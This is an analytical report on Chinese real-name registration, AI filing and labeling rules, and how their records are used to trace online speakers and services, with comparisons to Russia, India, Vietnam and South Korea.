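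These limits affect only a small part of what people ask, so most users could go for weeks without noticing one. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tested models with Wikipedia articles between July and September 2025. DeepSeek refused 2.5 percent of the time in English and 2.7 percent in Chinese, compared with 3.9 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. But the topics DeepSeek refused included freedom of speech in China and the political persecution of intellectuals.

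### Filing, liability, training data and caution

Chinese companies would have reason to censor their chatbots even without the filing procedure. Article 4 of the 2023 measures prohibits content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image, both before and after launch. Filing lets officials check for such content in advance. Because the same companies face both the ban and the check, neither Pan and Xu nor Liu and colleagues can measure the effect of each separately.

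The measures may have made models refuse more often. Of the four Chinese models in Pan and Xu's study, ChatGLM refused least often and was the only one released before the measures took effect in August 2023. But ChatGLM also came out of academic research, which may have made its developers less cautious, and a single model is weak evidence.

The evidence of pressure after launch is more direct. Pan and Xu cite an official report on a campaign against AI abuse between April and July 2025, in which Baichuan stopped using questionable data sources and companies including 360 made their software better at blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content. The regulator can demand such changes at any time, so it does not depend on filing alone.

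Training data must explain some of the pattern. Decades of censorship have removed mentions of many events from the Chinese-language internet, while state media have filled it with official accounts. A study in *Nature* found more than three million documents linked to Chinese state media in CulturaX, a public data set used to train language models (reported in Fortune, 2026). The share is much larger in some languages with little online text. State media make up as much as 17.8 percent of web data in Uyghur, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026).

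This influence can reach models whose developers never deal with the CAC. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* found signs of it in every model it tested. The American models in Liu and colleagues' experiment also refused requests about China more often than requests about other countries, by about 23 percentage points. Training data may be the cause, or the developers may have taught their models to be careful about exposing people in China to danger. Either way, part of the difference between how models treat requests about China and requests about other countries does not come from China's filing process.

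But training data cannot easily account for the rest. If it were the main cause, the language of the question would probably matter more than the origin of the model. Pan and Xu found that all models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the difference between Chinese and non-Chinese models was much larger. That difference narrowed on 30 less sensitive topics, which also makes weak technology an unlikely explanation. And Kimi knew how to organize a petition, since it explained how to do so in Canada.

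Missing data better explains some of the false answers. A model trained on little text about Liu Xiaobo may generate a false biography, as language models often do with obscure people. But the developer may have removed the relevant pages to meet the standard's limits on training data, in which case regulation caused the gap.

Companies are probably more restrictive than officials require because they are cautious. The Chinese models refused 42 percent of requests that criticized a government without asking for help in organizing anyone, even though they could recognize the difference. When Liu and colleagues asked the models to classify such requests, the three that always cooperated labeled them correctly 95 percent of the time. A company risks punishment if it allows a forbidden answer, but mostly risks annoying a customer if it refuses a harmless question. The standard's 5 percent limit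 on needless refusals is supposed to counter this, but the company chooses the test questions.

A better test would compare a company's public chatbot with the version it sells to businesses for internal use, which does not normally need a filing. If both refused the same questions, filing would probably explain little of the difference between Chinese and foreign models. If the business version answered much more freely, the requirements for public services would be the likely cause, although it would be hard to separate the effect of the ban on illegal content from that of the pre-launch test.

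## How the records are used against speakers and services, and with what effect

Once the Shanghai company's chatbot is open to the public, officials can use the registration and filing records to find the person who wrote something or to act against a service. They need a verified name mainly to punish an individual, since they can usually have a post deleted, an account closed or a chatbot taken down without one.

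### From a post to a person

Suppose a user copies one of the chatbot's answers onto Weibo and the police object to the post. Weibo's logs link the post to an account, a time and an internet address, and the account's phone number links it to a name. The police have to act before Weibo deletes the logs, which the Cybersecurity Law requires it to keep for at least six months.

Officials can also use the records to trace a suspicious phone card to a person's accounts on many services. Under Article 22 of the National People's Congress' anti-fraud law, the police and telecom regulators can require internet companies to check every account registered with a phone card suspected of involvement in fraud. Article 24 requires companies that resolve or redirect domain names to keep logs that make those steps traceable.

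In 2017 Tan Qindong, a doctor, questioned online whether Hongmao Liquor, a well-known medicinal drink, was toxic. *The Value of Social Media Anonymity* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that police used Tan's real-name registration to arrest Tan in January 2018 for damaging the company's reputation. Tan spent more than three months in detention, and the company withdrew its complaint after Tan's wife apologized. The registration may not have been the police's only way to identify Tan, since the company had also sued the doctor.

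Companies also need names to file lawsuits. In 2022 Cloud Live Technology Group sued three users of Guba, a stock message board, for allegedly inventing facts about it. Verified identities were probably important, because it is hard to sue someone known only by a nickname. The court ruled against the company because the users had only expressed disappointment with its performance.

An early AI case also depended on account records. In 2023, police in Gansu province investigated a false report of a train crash that had appeared on more than 20 accounts on Baidu's blogging platform. They connected the accounts to a company in Shenzhen and detained its owner, surnamed Hong, who had allegedly used ChatGPT to write several versions of the story. The police did not need any records from OpenAI, which made the chatbot.

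In other cases the authorities could identify the speaker without real-name registration. In December 2019 the Wuhan doctor Li Wenliang used a private WeChat group to warn former classmates about a new illness. Screenshots showing Li's name spread online, and within days the police had summoned him to sign a written reprimand.

Platforms can also silence people without identifying them, by closing their accounts. Weibo suspended the law professor Lao Dongyan during the dispute over the national online ID and permanently suspended a philosophy professor who had written a critical essay, according to CHRD and ARTICLE 19. But a verified phone number can make a ban last longer, because the platform can refuse to open another account for the same number.

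These cases show that the police can trace speakers, but not how often they do so. All of these people had published something or sent it to others. A private prompt to a chatbot leaves a similar record, and the generative AI rules require the company to report users it catches breaking the law. The Shanghai company could therefore prompt an investigation by reporting a user before any post appears.

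### How labels help to trace AI output

Since September 1, 2025, companies in China have had to label AI-generated content in two ways, under measures issued by the CAC, MIIT, the MPS and the broadcasting regulator. People can see or hear the first label, such as a line of text on an image. The second is in the file's metadata (information stored with a file but not normally displayed). It must include a statement that AI generated the content, the provider's name or code, and a content number.

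Police can use the hidden label in a fake photo of a flood to identify the service that made it, which saves time when more than a thousand filed services could have done so. The service can then look up the label's content number in its logs, find the account that requested the image and give the police the user's phone number. The label does not have to contain the user's name.

A provider may give a user a file without the visible label if the user asks for it and the user agreement makes the user responsible for labeling. The provider must then record who received the file and keep that record for at least six months. Providers must therefore keep the details of the users best able to pass off AI content as real.

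Platforms must check uploaded files for hidden labels and tell viewers when they find one. They must also add their own name or code to the metadata, so a file can show both where it was made and where it was published. The measures ban people from maliciously removing or forging labels. But a screenshot normally loses the original file's metadata, and text copied from a chatbot into a post carries none. Labels will therefore work best for tracing careless users, while the publishing platform's logs remain useful whether or not the label survives.

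Regulators have mostly enforced the labeling rules against accounts and platforms. In February 2026 they announced that they had penalized 13,421 accounts and removed over 543,000 items (TechNode, *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI generated content*, 2026). The violations included invented incidents and impersonations of public figures. In April they punished three platforms with measures such as warnings and orders to correct their practices (Xinhua, *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations*, 2026). These actions did not require users' legal names, although regulators also penalized responsible individuals at the platforms.

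The police have pursued individual users as well. The June 2026 issue of *人工智能月刊*, a bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree, lists five cases of AI-made rumors that police in Shanxi province had publicized. It also lists a case of someone using AI to fake a police interview to attract business. The police had to identify the person responsible in each case, and registration records are an obvious place to look. In the fake interview case they may have had an easier route, because someone seeking customers has to provide a way to be contacted.

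### Action against services without a filing

Officials and app stores can check the public list to see whether a chatbot has a filing number, without tracing anyone. Han Kun Law Offices reported that an app store removed ChatGPT apps in 2023, citing missing permits. The store did not have to show that any app had produced illegal content.

Since 2025 the CAC has run national campaigns against AI misuse that also target unfiled services. Its Shanghai office named unregistered AI services as one of six priorities, alongside tools that undress people in photos and unauthorized copying of faces or voices, according to TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025). The 2026 campaign also set out to check whether large models had complied with registration, according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026).

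The 2025 national totals come from MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative* (2025), and the July 2026 totals come from the Merits & Tree bulletin for that month.

| Campaign | AI products or services | Accounts | Posts or other content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai, late April to June 2025 | About 2,700 agents | More than 1,400 | More than 820,000 |
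| National, April to June 2025 | More than 3,500 | Nearly 3,700 | More than 960,000 |
| National, April to early July 2026 | More than 14,000 | More than 26,000 | More than 6 million |

If the national total for 2025 includes Shanghai's, the city accounted for roughly three-quarters of the products. Shanghai may have enforced the rules more strictly, or it may have counted small agents that other cities ignored. Either way, a small company there has more reason than most to complete its paperwork.

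The figures don't show how many services lost access because they had not filed. The 2026 total also includes products with weak content filters, poisoned training data or missing labels. In Chinese, the CAC said it "dealt with" the 14,000 products, which may include warnings, whereas MLex's *China removes 14,000 illegal AI products in nationwide cleanup* (2026) describes them all as removed. A later summary, the OECD's *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026), gives only 2,400 apps but 49,000 accounts, so it must count different things or cover a different period.

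The 2026 campaign also changed what private companies check. Merits & Tree reports that Huawei added a special review of generative AI filings and labels to its app store. This may matter more than the removals, because the review can keep an app from being listed at all. A private company also now enforces the filing rule between campaigns as well as during them.

Local cases more often involve both paperwork and content violations. Regulators in Chongqing penalized four AI providers for breaking the generative AI rules and the Cybersecurity Law, according to MLex's *China's Chongqing penalizes AI providers for illegal generative services, content violations*. In December 2025 the city announced penalties against another platform, whose operator had not set up the required security and content controls and whose chatbot had generated prohibited material, according to MLex's *Chinese AI platform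 penalized for cybersecurity lapses, illegal content* (2025). Officials could have found this violation by using the chatbot, and a filing would mainly have helped them identify whom to penalize.

The CAC has also publicized model cases. The ten it published in September 2025 included one involving a technology company in Zhejiang and covered the security assessment required for deep synthesis, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China published typical network security cases*. Providers can also face criminal charges. In January 2026 judges heard an appeal in what the Merits & Tree bulletin for that month calls the country's first case of an AI service provider sentenced over obscene content.

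Officials must know who an operator is to fine or prosecute it, and the operator of an unfiled service has not given the CAC its details. They can ask the app store, because Article 23 of the anti-fraud law requires app distributors to verify the identities of developers and operators. If the service is only a website, the cloud provider's customer record may be the best way to identify the operator. Customer identification therefore helps most against operators who skipped the later procedures but rented a server under their own name.

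### Did real names make people post less?

On March 16, 2012, Weibo and its competitors began requiring users to register their real identities before posting. Fu, Chan and Chau (2013), in *Assessing Censorship on Microblogs in China*, tracked 166,725 users who had posted at least once in the 99 days before the rule. In the 99 days after it, 57,155 of them, or 34.3 percent, posted nothing.

The effect may be smaller than it sounds, because some people stop posting in any three-month period and the study does not give a normal rate for comparison. Total posts fell for about a month and then recovered, and the fall was not statistically significant. The day before the rule took effect, the party also removed Bo Xilai, the powerful leader of Chongqing, which was likely to increase censorship by itself.

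Fu and colleagues then found that users who said they were from mainland regions covered by the rule had about twice the odds of stopping as those from Hong Kong, Macau, Taiwan or elsewhere. They also matched 3,000 users who had stopped with 3,000 similar users who had not, and compared 437,153 of their earlier posts. Those who stopped had more often mentioned political subjects such as Wang Lijun, a key figure in the Bo scandal, and the annual meetings of China's legislature.

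This is the study's best evidence of self-censorship, but the two groups may have differed in when they posted as well as in how political they were. The words that distinguished users who stopped also included Women's Day, White Day (a gift-giving day on March 14) and Lei Feng, whom China commemorates every March 5, and the legislature met in the same two weeks.

The researchers also could not tell whether someone had fallen silent or opened another account. Enforcement was patchy too. In February 2012 the chief executive of Sina, which runs Weibo, said that more than 40 percent of new users had failed verification, according to GISWatch, a report series on internet rights. The study is evidence of a possible effect on some political users, but not of a general retreat from posting. Interviews can reveal more about people's reasons, though the samples are usually small. *Managing the micro-self*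 drew on 22 interviews with users and Weibo editors in 2012 and 2013, and describes a broad range of experiences.

The CAC extended real-name registration across online services in March 2015. Gao and colleagues used the change to study Guba, which has a separate message board for every company listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. They compared companies whose boards were busy in 2014 with those whose boards were quieter, using 14,770 yearly observations from 2010 to 2019.

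After the rule, posts became fewer, shorter and less original, and negative posts fell more than positive ones. Posts on the boards also became less useful for predicting bad earnings news. Companies that investors had discussed heavily before the rule lost more value. A one-standard-deviation increase in the number of earlier posts was associated with a 5 percent lower ratio of market value to assets, or about US$95 million for an average company.

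The drop in negative posts is consistent with self-censorship, and users could not easily move to another Chinese site without registering. The estimate of lost value is less certain because share prices crashed in the summer of 2015, and popular stocks may have fallen further for reasons unrelated to anonymity. Gao and colleagues tested whether these companies had been overvalued and concluded that they had not. They also found that prices reacted negatively when the government announced the rule, months before the crash. The study offers little evidence about political speech, since a complaint about a company's accounts carries different risks from a complaint about the party.

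*User Anonymity and Information Quality of Social Media*, another study of investors, reached a more favorable result. It compared two popular stock platforms that introduced real-name checks at different times and found that information quality improved on the platform that moved first. Most of the improvement came from very active users who stayed and became "more prudent in posting." Prudence could mean checking a rumor before repeating it, or keeping quiet about a true but risky fact. The two results may partly reflect different judgments of the same behavior. Neither study can show how much of what disappeared was false.

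### What location labels did to criticism

Weibo already had users' internet addresses when it began displaying their locations in April 2022, so the change gave the police no new information. Any effect had to come from other users seeing those locations, or from the reminder that Weibo knew where people were.

*User Location Disclosure Fails to Deter Overseas Criticism but Amplifies Regional Divisions* (Yang and Xu, 2025) uses data from 165 government and media accounts that the researchers were already monitoring when location labels appeared on Weibo. Their software checked posts and the top 20 comments every five minutes, so it captured many comments before censors could remove them. Weibo applied the policy 16 minutes after announcing it, which left users almost no time to prepare. It also briefly showed locations on older comments by mistake, so the researchers could see where people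 had posted from before the change.

Officials had said the labels would counter foreign interference, but overseas users' comments on international posts rose from 0.41 to 0.78 per post before returning to normal. People in China largely stopped commenting on posts about particular provinces.

| Comments per post about a province | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All users in China | 8.21 | 0.42 |
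| Users from other provinces | 6.10 | 0.42 |
| Users from the same province | 1.85 | 0.15 |

The share of critical comments on these posts fell too, mostly because outsiders had left. Replies that insulted people for where they came from increased sharply. Yang and Xu conclude that users feared one another more than the state. They argue that people who feared the police would have been most careful when commenting on their own province, where local officials could more easily reach them.

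The numbers only partly support this. Comments by local users initially fell by 92 percent, almost as much as the 93 percent fall among outsiders, but unlike outsiders, locals soon came back. The argument therefore depends on that recovery, and the study covers only the 11 days after the change. It also covers only the most visible comments on prominent official accounts, so it cannot show whether critics moved to less visible places.

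In *Location, Location, Reaction*, Li, Xu and Guo (2026) compared more than 160,000 comments from before and after the change. They found that negative sentiment fell under government accounts but rose under other accounts, especially in reposts. This suggests that people were careful in front of officials and angrier elsewhere. The pattern fits self-censorship better than a general fear of other users, although negative comments are not always political.

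Zhang and Xu (2025), in *The Effects of IP Address Revelation on Location-Based Name-Calling and User Engagement*, agree with Yang and Xu about hostility, which they found discouraged thoughtful contributions and kept users from some regions out of the discussion. So location labels probably did reduce participation in some places, but the studies differ on how much of the decline came from fear of the authorities. None of them tests what happens when the police can trace a name that other users cannot see, as is usual in China.

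### Fraud, abuse and the double use of records

Identity checks should make some kinds of fraud harder. A gang that needs hundreds of phone numbers has to find hundreds of people willing to register them, and each number can lead the police to the gang's other accounts. The anti-fraud law also limits how many phone cards and bank accounts one person may hold. After a theft, a verified account can help the police find the person who received the money, or at least the person who sold the account.

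None of the studies above measures fraud, so they can't show whether identity checks reduce it. Even a large fall in fraud after the anti-fraud law took effect in December 2022 would be hard to attribute to the checks, because the same law introduced rapid freezing of payments, blocking of faked caller numbers and public warnings. Any of these could have reduced losses without identity checks on cloud customers or social media users. A useful test would compare similar services that introduced the checks at different times, as the study of the two stock platforms did.

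The evidence on abuse is slightly better. Fu and colleagues cite an evaluation of South Korea's earlier real-name rule that found less uninhibited behavior, mainly among people who posted little. The improvement on the stock platform also suggests that some users behave more responsibly when they can be identified. But location labels increased regional insults, so it matters whether identifying information goes to the platform or to the public.

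The same record can serve both crime control and the punishment of speech. The offense used against Tan protects businesses from damaging lies, and a company smeared by a competitor would want the police to find the culprit. But Tan was a doctor jailed for raising a question about a medicine. Laws on rumors similarly covered both Hong's invented train crash, which could have frightened workers' families, and Li Wenliang's warning about a real disease. In each case the police could say they were acting against false information, and nothing in an identity record would show that they were wrong.

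The draft cybercrime law would extend this overlap to AI. It would require service providers to watch for and report AI-generated "rumors," according to Human Rights Watch. People punished under the law could also be banned from leaving the country for six months to three years. That may be reasonable for a fraud ring's organizer who is likely to flee, but it would be severe for someone who shared an inaccurate story.

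### Limits on police access

Article 40 of China's constitution protects the privacy of correspondence and lets the police and prosecutors inspect it only for national security or criminal investigations, as CHRD and ARTICLE 19 note. Read literally, this exception does not cover minor offenses that the police punish without a criminal case, as they often do for online rumors.

The restriction has had some effect. In 2019 a commission of the national legislature objected to local rules that let traffic police read and copy drivers' call records after accidents, because the rules conflicted with the protection of correspondence. But the name behind an account may not count as correspondence, in which case Article 40 protects what people write in private more than it protects their identity.

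Other limits depend mainly on approval within the police. Officers need permission from the head of their own department to obtain electronic data from a company in a criminal case, and they must send the company a formal notice. Secret interception is reserved for serious crimes and requires approval from the head of a city-level or higher police force. Neither requires a judge's permission. Under the Personal Information Protection Law, state bodies may collect only what their duties require and must notify the people concerned, unless notice would interfere with their work.

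These rules can stop an officer from looking up a neighbor out of curiosity, since there should be no approved case to justify the request. They offer less protection when senior officers want the information themselves. Cloud and chatbot companies also can't easily object, because the Cybersecurity Law requires them to assist and they need the authorities' permission to operate.

Prosecutors provide an outside check, though it usually comes late. In April 2018, after a public outcry, they returned Tan's case to the police for insufficient evidence, and Tan was released from detention. By then the police had already obtained the name and made the arrest.

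The draft cybercrime law would expand what companies must hand over without adding court review. Article 51 would require them to give the police technical assistance and decryption to "safeguard national security" and investigate terrorism, according to Human Rights Watch. A chatbot company that encrypts its users' conversations but keeps the keys would have to decrypt those conversations on request.

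## Other states that require hosting customers to identify themselves

Russia and India make hosting companies check who their customers are. Vietnam requires online services in general to verify their users' accounts. South Korea required large websites, but not hosts, to verify anyone who posted, until its Constitutional Court struck down the rule in 2012.

| | Russia | India | Vietnam | South Korea, 2007–2012 |
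|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | None in the law | Handling cyber incidents; national security; public order | National security; state interests; citizens' rights | Less abuse and defamation; redress for victims |
| Who must identify themselves | Anyone who rents hosting | Customers of data centers, cloud, virtual server and VPN companies | Holders of online accounts | People who post on large websites |
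| How long companies keep records | Three years, for hosts that run their own network | Five years after the customer leaves | At least 24 months, under a 2022 decree to the previous law | Until six months after the post disappears |
| Who can obtain them | The Federal Security Service (FSB) | CERT-In, the government's computer emergency response team | The state's cybersecurity forces | Investigators, on request |

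### Russia: from a register of hosts to a ban on customers

Russia built its system by amending its existing laws on information and on telecommunications. The State Duma's *Федеральный закон от 31 июля 2023 г. № 406-ФЗ* (2023) allows a host to provide computing power only to customers who have passed an identity check. The host must also notify Roskomnadzor, the media and communications regulator, which enters the host in a register. Since February 1, 2024, hosts outside the register may not operate. If a host breaks the rules, Roskomnadzor gives it up to ten working days to correct the problem and can then remove it from the register, which would bar it from operating.

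Russia's law gives no reason for the identity check. Rucenter tells its hosting customers that the purpose is internet security (*Identification of hosting owners*). The law firm Gorodissky thinks the aim is stronger state supervision of hosting (*Russia Introduced New Requirements for Hosting Providers*, 2024). The neighboring clauses support Gorodissky's view, since they require hosts to equip their systems for use by the security and investigative agencies and to keep those agencies' methods secret.

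Customers can pass the check with a Russian digital signature, a Russian company's registration papers, or a payment from a bank account in Russia or the Eurasian Economic Union, a trade bloc of former Soviet states. At Rucenter, one card payment is enough if the cardholder is the person named in the contract. Foreign firms will struggle to meet these conditions, so Gorodissky expects them to buy hosting through a local representative or intermediary. The host's records might then list the Shanghai company's Moscow server under the intermediary's name.

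The law sets no minimum amount of computing power and does not mention AI training. Russian law does not define computing power either, and Gorodissky thinks the rules may exclude colocation, where customers install their own machines in somebody else's building. A law creating a separate register of data centers took effect on March 1, 2026. According to the law firm Pepeliaev Group (2025), it covers data centers and their operators and bans cryptocurrency mining on the premises. The firm's summary mentions no duty to identify customers, which suggests that a government can track where its country's computing capacity is without collecting customers' names.

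The 2023 law also covers website users. If a Russian website requires users in Russia to log in, it must authenticate them through a Russian mobile number, the state services portal, the state biometric system or another login system under Russian control.

The law does not say how long hosts must keep customers' details. But many hosts run their own network with an autonomous system number, which identifies the network to the rest of the internet. Other rules require any organization with such a network to keep users' registration details, locations, payments and actions for three years, according to *Russia’s surveillance expansion isn’t really about telecoms anymore*, an explainer from the independent Russian news outlet Meduza.

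The FSB can obtain much of this through SORM, a surveillance system that keeps a company's equipment connected directly to the agency's own. Chinese police, by contrast, normally have to send a company a notice before they receive a user's data. Since April 1, 2026, the FSB has also been able to demand free copies of any organization's databases, except those it already receives through SORM. According to Meduza, a ministry order that the press had described as a large expansion of surveillance mostly supplied technical specifications for data that companies already had to hand over.

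Roskomnadzor has used its powers most visibly against foreign hosts. In April 2024 it blocked the websites of eight of them (Interfax's *Russian telecoms regulator blocks websites of 8 hosting providers*). It acted under the "landing law," which is separate from the hosting rules and requires foreign internet companies with more than 500,000 daily Russian users to open an office in the country (Kozlov's *Russia cracks down on foreign hosting providers* (2024)). The regulator said it had blocked only the hosts' own sites and advised Russians to use domestic providers (TASS's *Only information resources of foreign web hosting companies blocked in Russia*). In December it threatened Amazon Web Services, GoDaddy, Hetzner and others with restrictions for ignoring the hosting rules (Interfax's *Russia might restrict operations of Amazon cloud platform, other web hosting providers* (2024)).

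The checks have since become stricter and increasingly run through the state. Since September 1, 2026, owners of .ru, .рф and .su domains have had to identify themselves through Gosuslugi, the state services portal. Days before the deadline, the government had still not adopted the detailed procedure, according to B1's *Identification of domain name administrators* (2026). In July, the digital ministry discussed extending the portal check to individuals who rent hosting, which would link each dedicated internet address to a verified person (Vesti, 2026). Hosts asked the ministry to exempt foreign customers (CNews, 2026) and warned that users might leave (Sostav, 2026).

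A proposal reported on October 1 goes further. Hosts could have to refuse servers for a year to any VPN or proxy owner on a special Roskomnadzor list, according to The Moscow Times' *В России начнут наказывать владельцев серверов за размещение VPN* (2026). They would also have to ask customers what they need a server for. People in Russia can barely reach Instagram, Facebook or YouTube without a VPN, as Human Rights Watch's *Disrupted, Throttled, and Blocked* (2025) describes. A host that knows its customers' identities and purposes could help the state cut off the services people use to get around censorship.

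### India: a cybersecurity rule with a long customer record

India's rule came from an agency rather than from parliament. CERT-In's *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act* (2022), dated April 28, apply to data centers, cloud companies, VPN services and providers of virtual private servers. These companies must record:

- the customer's validated name, address and contact numbers
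- the dates of hire and the purpose of hiring the service
- the internet addresses the customer uses
- the email address, internet address and time of registration
- the customer's "ownership pattern," which for a company presumably means its owners

This is more than China's anti-fraud law asks of a cloud customer. An investigator who traces an attack to a rented server could use the record to learn who rented it, when, and who owns the company. But the directions do not explain how a provider should validate a name or how specific a stated purpose must be, so a provider that wants to keep the customer might accept an answer as vague as "business use".

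CERT-In says that companies often lacked the information needed to investigate cyber incidents. It also cites India's sovereignty, defense, public order and the prevention of incitement to serious crime as reasons for its directions. The agency may demand information, even in near real time, to respond to or prevent cyber incidents. The directions do not require a court order or oblige CERT-In to report how often it makes these demands, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether customer records have helped to catch attackers.

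A separate clause requires companies to keep system logs in India for 180 days. Official FAQs later allowed companies to keep logs abroad if CERT-In can get them on request. Conventus Law points out that the FAQs are only advisory, which leaves companies to choose between following the clause as written and relying on the more lenient FAQs. Nishith Desai Associates, an Indian law firm, questions whether the logging requirement is proportionate under the Supreme Court's privacy ruling in *Puttaswamy* and suggests limiting it to logs relevant to security.

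The strongest resistance concerned VPNs. SFLC.in, an Indian digital rights group, objected in its *Comments on New CERT-In Direction* that many VPN companies keep no logs of customer activity and had never collected the details CERT-In wanted. ExpressVPN, Surfshark and NordVPN removed their servers from India in mid-2022 and kept serving Indian customers from servers abroad. The rule therefore probably produced few records from the companies whose customers cared most about anonymity.

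Other companies asked for more time. CERT-In gave small and medium-sized firms until September 25, 2022, and also postponed the duty to validate customers' names, addresses and contact numbers. Neither change shortened the five-year retention period.

### Vietnam: verified accounts and forbidden speech

Vietnam's identification rules start with user accounts rather than servers. Decree 147, issued in November 2024, requires social networks to verify users by a Vietnamese mobile number or, if they have none, a personal identification number. Unverified users may read but not post, comment or share.

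Vietnam's National Assembly passed a Cybersecurity Law with a wider scope on December 10, 2025. It took effect on July 1, 2026 and replaced two older laws, including the Cybersecurity Law of 2018. Companies that provide services on telecommunications networks or the internet must verify account information, identify internet addresses, retain certain user data, remove illegal content and cooperate with the state's cybersecurity forces, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam’s new Cybersecurity Law to come into effect 1 July 2026*. This wording seems broad enough to include cloud companies, though it does not specifically mention customers who rent servers.

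Foreign companies that process Vietnamese users' data must store it in Vietnam and, under certain conditions, open a branch or representative office there. A company with local staff and servers will find it harder to refuse a police request.

People's Army Newspaper's *Stronger legal framework for cybersecurity* presents Vietnam's new cybersecurity law as a defense of national security, state interests and the rights of organizations and individuals. The Ministry of Public Security manages internet address identification and account verification. The law also bans online content that opposes the state, including propaganda that "distorts or defames the government," in the words of VietNamNet's *Vietnam approves new cybersecurity law with strict digital ID verification* (2025), and has a chapter on high-tech crime. As in China, police could use the same verified accounts to pursue fraudsters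 or critics. It is too early to tell how they will use the law.

### South Korea: what real names did to abuse

South Korea first applied identity checks to election-related websites in 2005. *The Implementation and Effects of Real Name Verification Policy on Internet* describes that rule as politically motivated, because online media had become a powerful means of political participation. The broader rule of 2007 had wide public support after a series of cases in which anonymous users exposed people's identities and attacked them.

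The 2007 rule covered portals and video or other user-content sites with at least 300,000 daily users, and news sites with at least 200,000. In 2009 the government lowered the threshold to 100,000 for every kind of site, and the number of sites covered rose from 37 to 153. Users could still post under a nickname. Most sites paid credit agencies to check a user's name against a resident registration number, mobile number or credit card.

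Researchers agree that people posted less, at least at first. Comments on the portal Daum fell clearly after the rule and seem to have kept falling. *An empirical analysis of the effect of the real-name system* (2010) found that posts and replies declined on another well-known portal and that users deleted more of what they had written.

The evidence on abuse is mixed. The 2010 study found that slander and swearing did not decline in original posts but did decline in replies to slanderous posts. Knowing that the site had their names may have stopped people from joining a quarrel but not from starting one. Cho and Kim, in *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, treated the 2007 rule as a natural experiment. A later study by Cho and another colleague describes this and related work, based on two million comments, as evidence of a short-term benefit.

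That later study, *The impacts of identity verification and disclosure of social cues on flaming* (Cho and Kwon, 2015), examined 26 sites during the two-week campaign before the April 2012 general election. The rule was still law, but the government had announced its end, and some news sites had already stopped checking identities while others had not. Compulsory checks increased abusive comments. Letting users log in voluntarily with a social media account, which showed their profile to other readers, reduced abuse significantly.

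Cho and Kwon treat the split between the sites as random, but each site chose whether to keep the checks, and a site with an abuse problem had more reason to keep them. This makes their finding of an increase weaker than their finding that the rule brought no obvious benefit. The regulator's own research also found little benefit. Malicious comments fell by only 0.9 percent, according to Poynter (2012).

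### Why the Constitutional Court rejected the rule

Three internet users and the news site Media Today challenged the rule in 2010. The users had tried and failed to comment anonymously on YouTube and two news sites. On August 23, 2012, the Constitutional Court of Korea unanimously found the rule unconstitutional. Its reasoning is in *Confirmation of unconstitutionality of Article 44-5, Paragraph 1, Sub-paragraph 2*, which law professor Keechang Kim translated.

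The court accepted that reducing abuse was a legitimate aim and that identity checks were a suitable means. It also rejected the users' claim that the rule amounted to prior censorship, because the checks did not depend on what a person wrote. But it objected to the rule's reach, because police could usually trace an offender through an internet address, a site could remove the post, and the victim could sue, all without registering everyone else. Someone could also defeat the checks by using another person's registration number.

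The retention period made this worse because it began only when a post was removed, so a site might keep the author's details indefinitely if the post stayed up. The court saw a growing risk of leaks and of investigators using the data for new purposes. It said the rule treated citizens "as if they are all potential wrongdoers."

The court also found little public benefit to weigh against these harms. The regulator's research showed no significant fall in defamatory or insulting posts. Korean users could move to foreign sites, and the regulator had exempted social networks, where a growing share of online discussion took place. Foreigners and overseas Koreans without a registration number could not post at all. The judges thought ordinary users would often stay silent because they were unsure what the law prohibited.

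### Did these states copy China?

South Korea began checking the identities of commenters on election sites in 2005 and on large websites in 2007. China adopted real names as national policy in 2012, so Korea did not copy that policy. *Real Names and Responsible Speech* finds that both governments wanted to deter fraud, slander and rumor. China may have learned from Korea, but the order of events does not prove it. When the court struck down Korea's rule, APC, an international network of digital rights groups, called Korea the only country with such a rule, but Weibo had already been applying one for five months.

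Nothing in the Indian directions or the Russian law depends on China's rules, although either government could have known about them. The clearest evidence of copying would be borrowed text, such as matching clauses or a drafting note that cites Chinese law. The Indian directions are based on India's Information Technology Act and, for cryptocurrency companies, reuse identity checks from India's central bank, securities regulator and telecom department. They also appeared months before China's anti-fraud law took effect, although China's filing rules for websites are much older. The Russian law adds hosting to existing Russian statutes and extends some telecom companies' duties to hosts.

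Vietnam is the most plausible case of Chinese influence. The US research organization Freedom House reported in 2018 that Vietnamese officials had attended a Chinese training session in April 2017, and that Vietnam's cybersecurity law of the following year closely resembled China's. This is evidence of contact followed by a similar law, but not of what the officials learned or whether they had already planned the law. Vietnam's ruling communist party also has its own reasons to want named accounts. A clause-by-clause comparison of the drafts would be better evidence than the dates.

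Russia has had contact with Chinese regulators too. Leaked records that Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty published in 2023 describe meetings between Roskomnadzor and the CAC from 2017 to 2019, where officials discussed how to control the internet. Those meetings may have shaped Russian thinking about VPNs and blocking, but they are weak evidence that China influenced a hosting law passed four years later, especially one that relies on SORM, Russia's own technology.

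The simplest explanation for most of these duties is that states adopted them independently, since investigators in any country who trace an attack to a rented server will want to know who rented it. This explains the identity check better than it explains a list of banned VPN owners, but Russia had its own reasons for that list too.

### Why only South Korea's rule fell

A court with the power to strike down a law was essential in South Korea, but Cho and Kwon note that the regulator had already announced in December 2011, eight months before the judgment, that it would repeal the rule. India also has independent courts and a constitutional right to privacy, yet the duty to keep customer records there survived its first months with only delays and advisory concessions.

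The Korean rule's narrow purpose also made it easier to challenge. It was supposed to reduce abusive posts, so researchers could count those posts, and the judges could use the regulator's own results. It would be much harder to show that India's directions had failed to protect public order or that Vietnam's law had failed to protect state interests, and Russia's law states no testable purpose.

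The Korean digital rights group Jinbonet campaigned against the country's identity rule for five years, according to APC. In July 2026, Russian hosts asked the FSB and Roskomnadzor only for easier checks on foreign customers (SecurityLab, 2026). In Vietnam, officials could treat a campaign against the identity rule as propaganda against the state.

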